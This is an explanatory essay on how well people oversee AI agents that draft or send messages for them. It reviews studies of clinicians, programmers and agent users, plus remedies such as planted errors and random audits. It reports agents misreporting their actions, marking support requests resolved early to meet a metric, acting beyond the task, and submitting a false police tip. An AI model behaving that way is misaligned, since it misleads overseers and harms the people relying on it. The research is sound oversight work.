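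Poor drafts explain part of the low use. After the New York hospitals improved the instructions given to the AI, use rose from 12 to 20 per cent. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from the records company Epic scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts that the hospital produced with two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought they would need less editing. Many of the published usage figures come from older systems, so they may be a poor guide to how people treat current drafts.

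Personal taste also affects which drafts people reject. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians judged whether replies by AI and by health professionals were usable as drafts. When several physicians judged the same reply, their agreement was barely better than chance. In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. If physicians rejected drafts mainly because they noticed errors, they should agree more about which ones to reject.

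Reading times might show how carefully clinicians check drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians in San Diego who had drafts with others who were waiting for them or had not volunteered. Access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before they began a reply by an estimated 21.8 per cent (plausible range 5 to 41 per cent). The time they spent on the reply didn't clearly change, and their replies grew 17.9 per cent longer.

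Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have read for longer because they were looking for invented facts or because they had two texts to read instead of one. In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed, and two drafts reproduced in the study are 103 and 160 words long. An increase this small doesn't suggest that the physicians read the drafts closely or were very suspicious of them. However, they may have read more of the drafts after starting their reply, which the measure would not count as reading time.

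Some of them did check. In one exchange, a patient said the pharmacy had a particular dose of a medicine in stock, and the draft offered to prescribe it. The physician had learned from the pharmacy that the dose couldn't be split, worried that it was too strong, and asked the patient about side effects instead. The draft would have committed the physician to a prescription, much as the workshop's agent committed the owner to a delivery date.

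The 2026 study by Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth predicted how much editing AI drafts would need, but didn't observe or time any editing. It drew on more than 146,000 conversations in which clinicians had written all the replies themselves, at a hospital where nobody was using AI drafts. The researchers used most of the conversations to train models, had AI answer a few hundred test messages, and predicted how much a clinician would have to add or delete to turn each draft into a reply that an expert had written. The study has a reputation for showing that drafts create extra work, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) incorrectly reported it as an analysis of conversations in which drafts often needed editing.

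By that measure, the best models would save clinicians 25 to 26 per cent of the edits. A reply by another clinician would save 24 per cent, so much of the predicted editing reflects ordinary differences between professionals rather than mistakes by the AI. The prediction also assumes that clinicians insist on the answer they would have given, but the Indian eye doctors made no changes to three-quarters of the drafts they could edit. One measure of how much people let the AI decide is the gap between the editing they would need to do to make a draft their own and the editing they actually do.

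Clinicians' low use of drafts therefore looks more like selectiveness about mediocre drafts than vigilance against errors. It still protects patients, because errors in discarded drafts never reach them. Suppose 7 per cent of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, clinicians use 20 per cent of the drafts without regard to errors, and they miss two-thirds of the errors in those they use. About nine errors reach patients. If better drafts cut the error rate to 2 per cent but raise use to 80 per cent, about 11 do, at the same miss rate. These numbers are illustrative, but a hospital could lose the protection of low use in this way as its drafts improve.

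### From a clinic to a private inbox

Clinicians have advantages that most people lack when checking drafts of their messages. They have years of training and a professional duty to the patient. In San Diego, replies based on drafts stated by default that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" them. Clinicians also have a chart that collects a patient's history in one place, whereas a furniture maker may have the facts about one table spread over threads with a customer, a timber supplier and a delivery firm.

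In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician at Stanford examined 100 real drafts with the available record at hand and found errors in 57. About half of the drafts were chosen because software had flagged them, so this isn't the normal error rate. The physician also recorded many more breaches of the clinic's working routines than the software did. People who know how a workplace runs can evidently see problems in a draft that others miss, if they have time to look.

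A small business owner has some advantages over a physician, too. Many of the workshop's messages are simpler than a question about chest pain, and a furniture maker may have a dozen customers at a time, while a physician has hundreds of patients. The owner might recognise at once that a draft describes the wrong table. They can also let a message wait when a physician couldn't safely do so.

The biggest difference is the kind of knowledge that reviewing requires. The physicians in the simulation, like the radiologists who read mammograms, needed expertise, which a few weeks of using drafts wouldn't erase, but the workshop's owner needs to know this week's delivery date. The medical experiments therefore mostly test whether people apply knowledge they already have, and provide little evidence about what happens when using an agent keeps people from acquiring it. For example, they don't test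 whether clinicians who rely on drafts for a year know less about their patients.

A San Diego physician's comment suggests how the two problems might combine. The physician reported using the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because they "did not know the patients as well" and so had less need to customise the message. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leads people to rely on drafts most when they are least able to spot a mistake about the recipient. An owner who has lost track of an order would have the same reason to accept the agent's reply about it.

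## How well do people catch errors when agents act on their own?

In send mode, the workshop's owner can no longer stop a wrong reply before it goes out, and they don't have to look at any particular message afterwards. The physicians who reviewed drafts saw each reply and still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones.

Most research on overseeing agents that act on their own involves programming. People adopted coding agents early, and researchers can usually check whether code is correct by running it.

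### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. One had checked the work closely at first but stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Some people chose not to check unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One participant said that even a long exchange with an agent can take almost no thought if the person only types "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". An owner could therefore spend an hour a day with an agent and still supervise it badly.

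The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each. In each task, an agent wrote code to a list of requirements, and the programmer had to get it through automatic tests before handing it over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the tests fail in two, and had a silent error, one that produces no visible sign of failure, in the other two. The researchers had told the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

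The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. The rate varied from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an owner may not get better at checking an agent's work just by using one for longer. There is no comparable rate for the visible errors, because nobody could hand over a task until its tests passed.

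The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent errors they failed to fix, and their average confidence was only slightly higher for the ones they fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task they got right. An owner might learn more by asking "How carefully did I check this reply?" than "How sure am I that it's right?" But finding an error may also convince people that they checked carefully.

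### Checks that could not have found the error

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but much of it could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would probably have shown nothing wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

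| What the programmer did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Added a generic check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error after a check that revealed it | 26 |
| Fixed the error by reading and editing the code | 2 |

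Generic checks accounted for more than half of the missed errors. Programmers fixed the error in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence of it, and in two of the other 36. Better programmers may be more likely to choose a good check and to understand the result, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

In the workshop, a generic check of Thursday's reply would be reading it for tone or asking the agent whether it was sure. Comparing the date with the supplier's latest message could reveal the mistake, but an owner with 40 replies a day would be unlikely to do that for this one unless they had read Monday's message.

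After the programmers saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They made additional checks about as often as before but recognised more of the errors. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after learning of a failure. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, which the study could not rule out because every participant saw their results. People who delegate messages to an agent rarely get comparable feedback, such as a list of the week's wrong replies.

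A visible failure may also sharpen people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds for correspondence, someone who catches a garbled email from their agent might read the next reply closely but skim the one after.

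One in three tasks contained a silent error, far more than a good agent should produce. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the programmers might have done worse with a more reliable agent. But the programmers had no stake in the code, and one said he would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

### Finding errors in work one did not write

The programmers were all checking an agent's code, so their results don't show whether they would have caught more errors in their own code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared the two. The researchers asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. For a third program, participants only read a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted errors in all three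 programs and asked participants to find them.

| Program | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants said they spotted 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the chatbot-assisted code. This fits the generation effect. It also shows that memory helps people detect errors, which the word-list experiments could not.

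The difference between participants' own code and the chatbot-assisted code was modest, and the difference in speed only just reached statistical significance. The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of checking. It is a good choice for someone who wants a quick result and can tolerate a few more errors.

Participants found fewer errors in unfamiliar code and raised more false alarms. Of the marks they made, 13 per cent fell on correct code, compared with 2 per cent in their own programs. The equivalent in correspondence would be an owner "correcting" a reply that was right. If the comparison carries over, draft mode resembles the chatbot condition and send mode resembles the unseen program. But the participants knew there were errors to find and could see the whole program, whereas an owner in send mode may never open the message.

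Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study used a chatbot and had to assemble and run the code themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edited the code directly. Fifty-four computing students built a small web game, some with the agent and some with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. They then took a surprise quiz about their own code, with questions such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. During the quiz, they could see only the snippets of code included in the questions.

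The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions than those with the chatbot. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot user would have outscored about four-fifths of the agent users. Seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for six who accepted them without review. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on a test of background knowledge, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average on the questions. An owner who approves replies one at a time may similarly know more than one who approves them in batches, but less than one who writes them.

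The agent users rated their understanding lower but still preferred the agent. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the agent users did about as well as the chatbot users, because the agent's code gave them a better starting point. An owner who takes over well-kept correspondence might benefit in the same way.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

These experiments used errors in code, but an agent can also do things its user never wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents. With the help of an AI model, the researchers found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 types. At least four of the types matter for messages. The examples from the workshop are invented.

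| Type of failure | Share of the accounts | What it might look like in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what it did | 10.3% | The evening report lists a reply that the agent never sent |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | The owner asks for a delivery date, and the agent also changes the order |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | The agent accepts the later date for the oak |
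| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent tells one customer what another is paying |

Some of the real accounts resemble these. In one, an agent gave out customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. In another, the user measured how fast an agent resolved customers' support requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

Misreporting is especially troublesome in send mode, where the agent's report may be all the owner sees. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. The taxonomy might not cover Thursday's mistake, which was a failure to connect two messages. Mittal and colleagues left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, and this could count as one of them.

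The shares don't show how often each failure happens, since people post about what annoys or surprises them and most of the larger communities were about coding. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly. Each person read short descriptions of five types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types, people expected the failures they rated more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Misreporting and taking a consequential step without asking were both rated serious and hard to notice.

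These are opinions about detection, and nobody tested whether the users would have noticed a failure. Part of the correlation may also arise because people consider unnoticed failures more severe, since they have longer to do damage. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, but anyone who had experienced one without noticing would not have known to report it.

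The survey also suggests that people are unreliable judges of their own agent's record. When the researchers asked participants for an example of a failure before showing them any descriptions, only half gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Owners who can't recall any failures may therefore remember some when prompted.

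### An email sent without a final look

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied how people react when an agent sends a message. Twenty computing students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. In the others, it found a payment deadline, compared internships, planned a schedule and checked whether an assignment was ready to submit.

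Students wanted the agent to seek approval before acting more for the email (an average of 4.65 out of 5) than for any other task (2.85 or less). They also trusted the agent least on the email. All 20 said the riskiest part of that task was sending the email without confirmation, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting an action the agent took without approval, even when it did the job well.

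The students had asked the agent to send the email. One acknowledged this but still wanted to review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A final review lets people add something only they know, such as that the customer ordered the table for a wedding.

The students may have reacted partly to the quality of the email, since they rated the agent's success on that task at 3.70 out of 5, the lowest of the five tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only the email task involved sending anything, so the study can't separate the effect of sending from the task's other features. The study may also understate people's discomfort, because the email went to a test account, not a professor.

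There were no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have caught a mistake if they had seen the email first. People who want to approve messages may not check them carefully. The students were also new to agents and had only one email to think about, whereas someone who has approved 40 replies a day for three months may want to stop.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

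On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

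*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

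The incident shows that an agent's message can go unnoticed by both the agent's owner and the recipient. The spam filter prevented any harm, but it also meant that no detective rang to ask about the tip. Similarly, an owner who relies on complaints to reveal mistakes won't hear about a wrong quotation that lands in a customer's spam folder.

The incident is weak evidence of how often people miss such messages in their own correspondence. The tip came from an automated exercise inside a company, and nobody had asked the model to write to the police or was expecting a reply. A furniture maker would probably notice sooner if their agent contacted the police, if only because the message would look odd in the sent folder, but a message with a wrong delivery date would look normal there.

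### Code can be tested, a promise cannot

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had a written list of everything the code should do, and they could run the code as often as they liked without affecting anyone. A promise to deliver a table to a customer on the 14th is harder to check. Nobody has written down everything that makes it a good promise, and the only full test is whether the table arrives, by which time the customer has already acted on the promise.

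A promise can also be factually correct but wrong for the person who has to keep it. If the agent offers to take away a customer's old table for free, the workshop may be able to do it, but only the owner can say whether they would have offered. A promise can also become wrong after it is sent, as the table's date would have if the agent had confirmed it just before the supplier wrote.

Some parts of a message can be checked with something like a test, such as comparing a price with the price list. Commitments that depend on the owner's intentions or private knowledge are less like what the programming experiments measured.

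In other ways, messages are easier to check than code. Most routine replies are short, and a furniture maker can read every word of a reply about a table, while some of the programmers accepted code they did not fully understand. The success rate for correspondence could therefore as easily be above 39 per cent as below it. The finding that people can check an agent's work without checking the right thing seems more likely to apply to messages, because it doesn't depend on the material being code.

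### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured what people know about their own affairs after an agent has handled their correspondence for weeks. Balepur and colleagues come closest, because they asked students about their own work when the students couldn't look at it. But the students worked with the agent for only one session of less than an hour, and the web games they made, unlike correspondence, don't change while their makers are busy with something else.

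The companies that sell agents could presumably count how often users open the messages their agents have sent, which would show how much people inspect but not what they know. To find out what they know, researchers would need to ask people with and without agents surprise questions like those imagined for the workshop's owner. The people with agents would not necessarily do worse.

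## What keeps people informed while an agent answers for them?

An owner who answered all 40 of the day's messages would know about the oak but would have no use for an agent. Remedies for lost awareness therefore return only part of the work to the owner, and all of them use up some of the time that delegating saves. Some help people remember or understand their affairs, and others keep them paying attention to the agent.

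### Answering questions about a message

ResQ is a program that writes email replies but leaves the decisions in them to the person. It turns every point in an incoming email that needs an answer into a multiple-choice question. Clicking on a question highlights the passage it came from. The person chooses answers or types their own, and ResQ writes a draft for them to edit. For the supplier's message, one question might be whether the workshop can accept the later date. The owner would then have to make the decision that the agent made on Monday, which ought to help them understand its consequences.

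*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ResQ with 12 people in Japan. Each person answered six formal emails with ResQ, six by writing instructions for an AI, and six without AI. With ResQ, they produced more text per second and reported less effort than with either alternative. They also said it was easier to understand what the sender wanted. Independent raters preferred the ResQ replies to those written without AI.

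The participants rated their own understanding, but nobody tested what they knew. One said he "barely thought about the counterpart" because he was only choosing options. The study also excluded emails that could be answered with a word or a short phrase, which leaves out a lot of routine communication.

Eight other people then used ResQ on their own mail for five days. One of them, a student, found her emails easy to understand while she was answering them, but when her professor later asked about something they had discussed, she sometimes couldn't remember what had happened. This is much like the workshop owner's problem on Thursday. It is only one person's account, and people also forget emails they wrote themselves. Still, it suggests that a tool can help people understand emails while they reply but do little to help them remember those emails later. That would fit the generation effect,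 since people produce much less when they click "yes" than when they type out the new date.

### Replying sentence by sentence

A second design keeps the incoming message on the screen while people answer it. When they tap a sentence, a box opens below it where they can type a response or accept one of six suggestions. Another screen gathers the responses into a draft, which AI can polish.

*Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with typing and with having AI generate the whole reply. Each of 126 people answered nine emails on a phone, three by each method. Before each email they read a short briefing with facts to use in the reply, such as a date when they couldn't attend a school reunion or a discount that a workshop's owner had promised by telephone. The AI did not see the briefing, so the experiment tested whether people add what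 only they know.

| Method | Average time per reply | Replies missing a key fact |
|---|---|---|
| Typed without AI | 3.20 minutes | 13% |
| Sentence by sentence | 2.95 minutes | 23% |
| Whole reply generated | 2.03 minutes | 18% |

The sentence-by-sentence method did worst on the facts, and its small time saving over typing was not statistically reliable. Many participants weren't composing their replies. About 80 per cent of the suggestions they accepted had appeared before they typed anything, and they left 92 per cent of accepted suggestions unedited. For 136 of the 378 replies, they mostly skipped the sentence step and went straight to the AI draft. Across both methods, 49 per cent of the whole replies that AI wrote without participants' input lacked a key fact.

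These participants were paid, had reason to hurry, and lost nothing if a reply was poor. The AI model was also small by current standards, although a better one would also have lacked the information in the briefing. The experiment included no memory test, but it suggests that a tool meant to keep people composing should not offer them a finished sentence before they start writing.

### Taking some of the work back

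People can also do the whole job themselves for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this as a remedy for the complacency seen in earlier flight simulations. Over three half-hour sessions, participants again had to catch engine failures that the automated monitoring missed. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures did so. A third group left the automation on throughout.

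All the groups detected failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then spent ten of the 90 minutes working manually caught significantly more failures afterward, even with the automation running again.

The workshop's owner could do the equivalent by answering all the mail themselves for about half a day a week. The experiment concerned attention, since the participants could see everything they needed on their gauges. An owner would also learn something from the messages they answered. But an owner who answered the mail on Friday mornings would still miss Monday's message from the supplier, unless they also read back through the threads.

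The owner could do this at a quiet time. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends that automation do less when people have little to do, because too little work can also reduce their awareness. It cites several studies in which adjusting automation this way improved awareness and helped people keep their skills. Those studies involved control tasks, and their results may not apply to correspondence.

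### Practice with failures

Most people have heard that AI makes mistakes, but seeing the mistakes may affect them more. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

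People who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Experiencing one kind of failure apparently did not make people more careful about another. An owner who has seen the agent leave a complaint out of its summary might start checking the inbox but keep approving drafts with wrong dates. The finding is still more hopeful than *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training can't prevent automation bias.

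Training wears off, so some organisations regularly expose people to simulated failures. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest similarly planting known errors in an agent's output. A person who misses too many needs a break or more training.

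In the workshop, a separate program could plant an error in one draft a day, perhaps by moving a delivery date by a week. With two real errors in 200 weekly replies, five planted ones would raise the share of faulty drafts from 1 to 3.5 per cent. This should help a little, since rare errors are easier to miss. The planted errors would also give the owner prompt feedback, which seemed to help people in the programming experiment.

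Planting errors would also give a rough estimate of the share the owner catches. If the owner caught 12 of 20 in a month, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that matter, since someone who catches typos may still miss wrong dates.

Planted errors also risk creating false memories. In the experiments with doctored word lists, nearly half of the participants later remembered the planted word as genuine. A program that planted a false delivery date in a draft would have to keep that date from being sent and reveal it as soon as the owner approved or rejected the draft. Even then, the owner might remember the wrong date.

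### Deciding before the draft appears

Someone who sees a draft first may never form their own opinion. Cognitive forcing designs make people think at the moment of decision. One version hides the agent's proposal until the person has recorded their own. The workshop's owner would read the supplier's message, record whether to accept the date, refuse it or ask for half the oak now, and only then see the draft.

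This mainly protects understanding. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also leaves a record of what the person thought, which would help an owner who later couldn't remember whether they or the agent had agreed to the date. In another version, the person is asked a question before an important approval, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For the oak, the assumption is that no customer is waiting for it.

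Reading each message and choosing an answer is a large part of the work of replying, so an owner would have time to do this for only a few messages a day. Owners might also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. In the phone experiment, only 4 per cent of participants preferred to write without AI, although people left out the fewest facts when writing without it. Companies that compete for subscribers therefore have little reason to make cognitive forcing the default, and users who can switch it off probably will.

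### Approval requests

Approval requests, the usual safeguard in current products, keep people informed only if they read them. After approving many harmless replies, say, 40 a day, people stop looking closely at what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

One obvious remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. It could thank people and confirm receipt on its own, but need approval to accept a new date, change a price or make a promise. The owner would then have seen the supplier's message on Monday, but the agent could still have sent Thursday's reply, which only repeated a date the workshop had already given. Catching both would mean requiring approval for every reply that states a delivery date, so the owner would get more requests.

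Software could do some of the checking by comparing every date in an outgoing reply with the dates in a list of open orders and alerting the owner only when they conflict. That would catch Thursday's mistake if somebody had recorded that the table needs the oak. An approval request can also offer several courses of action, which would remind the owner of other timber merchants.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as approvals that get quicker while the share of rejections stays the same, or reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that employers could use such records to rate their staff, and that people who know about a measure may learn to satisfy it. Neither is much of a problem for an owner who looks at their own figures. But quicker approvals can also mean that the owner has become better at reading drafts.

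*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) presents approval requests as an example of a wider imbalance. Companies find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent has done. On Thursday the workshop's owner could have stopped the reply, but knew of no reason to.

### Reports that agents write about themselves

A daily digest of what the agent has promised would help keep people informed, and it takes only a few minutes to read. If a furniture maker's agent accepts a later delivery date for some oak, for example, the digest would list the change. The weakness is that the agent writes the digest. If it doesn't realise that the late oak affects a table, the digest won't mention the table. If it misunderstands a message, the digest will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

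Passi and Singh saw an example in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. Researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and only a review of the agent's steps exposed the shortcut.

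Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few well-chosen signs of trouble. One biologist used a simple graph of a walking fly's front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. For a furniture maker, a similar sign might be the timber's delivery date shown next to the table's due date.

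*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing people an agent's work, in three studies with 12 people each. The first study used an existing display that listed and summarised the agent's steps. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

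The second study compared shorter summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the steps looked reasonable.

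The third study added the checklist and the assumptions to the full display, with links to the evidence behind each item.

| | Existing display | Display with checklist and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but judging by the paper's detailed figures, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The four-point gain came from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the old display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, perhaps because of its green ticks. A tidy digest could likewise make the owner more confident without making them better informed.

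A digest would be more trustworthy if a separate program built it from the sent messages rather than from the agent's own account. It would also help to link each line to the message behind it, which is close to what Passi and Singh recommend. The digest could also list the agent's assumptions, which participants in the display studies found useful. The workshop's owner would learn more from "Assumed that no order depends on this delivery" than from "accepted".

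### Checking a random sample

An owner who doubts the digest can read some of the messages. Choosing them at random gives an estimate of the agent's error rate that doesn't depend on what the agent reports or which messages the owner finds suspicious.

If an owner checks n randomly chosen replies and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/n. An agent with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting all n replies right, and this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. It takes 300 clean checks to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. If the owner finds one error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

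At five checks a day, 300 checks take 12 working weeks. At a minute each, they add up to five hours.

The rule assumes that the owner recognises every error they see. If they notice only 80 per cent, they need 375 clean checks to support the same conclusion. If recognising an error requires private knowledge and they notice only 30 per cent, they need 1,000. Lost knowledge therefore weakens the audit as well as everyday checking, and the owner gets no sign of this because the errors they miss make the sample look cleaner. The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same for 12 weeks, which is unlikely if its maker updates the model in that time.

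Sampling sent messages can't reveal a message that the agent should have answered and didn't. It would be better to pick incoming messages at random and check whether and how the agent replied to each. The owner would also learn a little about their affairs. But if they checked five of 40 messages, they would have only a one-in-eight chance of picking the supplier's message on Monday. A sample this small can show how good the agent is, but it won't catch many of the agent's mistakes.

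### Two proposals from 2026

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that supervising erodes the abilities people need to supervise. They propose that developers build in well-placed friction and that employers provide breaks, task rotation, and regular practice without AI. They also worry about a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as evidence that an agent did well, hasty approvals could train the agent to write confident messages that are easy to skim.

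Passi and Singh's primer, published in July by the Data & Society research institute, sets out four conditions for effective supervision: people must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in early enough to matter. Passi and Singh think companies mostly provide ways to step in and some control, but do too little to help people understand the agent and see what it is doing. They want developers and employers to share the responsibility, so that users aren't blamed for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

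The two proposals largely agree, but Samir Passi co-wrote both, so they are not independent. Neither tests its remedies. Mitchell and colleagues take theirs mostly from research on other kinds of automation. Some of their evidence that AI use harms thinking is weak, including the disputed brain measurements from the essay study. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts. Owners might still adapt, but only if they found out about their agents' mistakes, many of which are never discovered.

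Much of the advice also assumes an organisation with staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. A furniture maker who works alone can't follow that recommendation, or hand the afternoon's checking to a fresh colleague.

A more serious objection is that friction cancels out the benefit of delegating. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. At the average times in the phone experiment, typing 40 replies would take 128 minutes. Generating them whole would save 47 minutes, but building them sentence by sentence would save only ten. Using the sentence-by-sentence method for every message would therefore lose nearly four-fifths of the time saved.

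The objection is much weaker when friction applies to only a few messages. Its strength then depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which messages should have friction.

### An arrangement for the workshop

The owner could begin with a crude rule that doesn't rely on the agent to judge which messages are important. The owner would answer every message from a supplier with an open order, and every message that asks for a date, a price or a promise. The agent would handle the rest in send mode. Suppose the owner has six messages a day to answer under this rule. When a date changes, they would type it into a list of open orders, next to the delivery date of the furniture that depends on it.

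The times below use the 3.2 minutes that typing a reply took in the phone experiment. The other times are guesses.

| What the owner does | Average time per day | What researchers have tested | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the six replies that matter most | 19 minutes | People remember words they produce better than words they read | That this holds for business email over months |
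| Types new dates into the list of orders | 5 minutes | The same effect, mostly with lists of words | That seeing two dates together makes the owner connect them |
| Follows five random messages to their replies | 5 minutes | The 3/n rule is mathematics | That the owner recognises the errors |
| Answers all the mail one morning a week | 11 minutes | Ten minutes of manual work improved detection in a flight simulation | That a morning a week is enough, or works for email at all |

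This adds up to 40 minutes a day, compared with 128 for typing everything. Nobody has tested the combination. Writing six replies a day might make the weekly morning unnecessary. The owner might also drop the random checks after a month without errors, which is when people usually start to relax.

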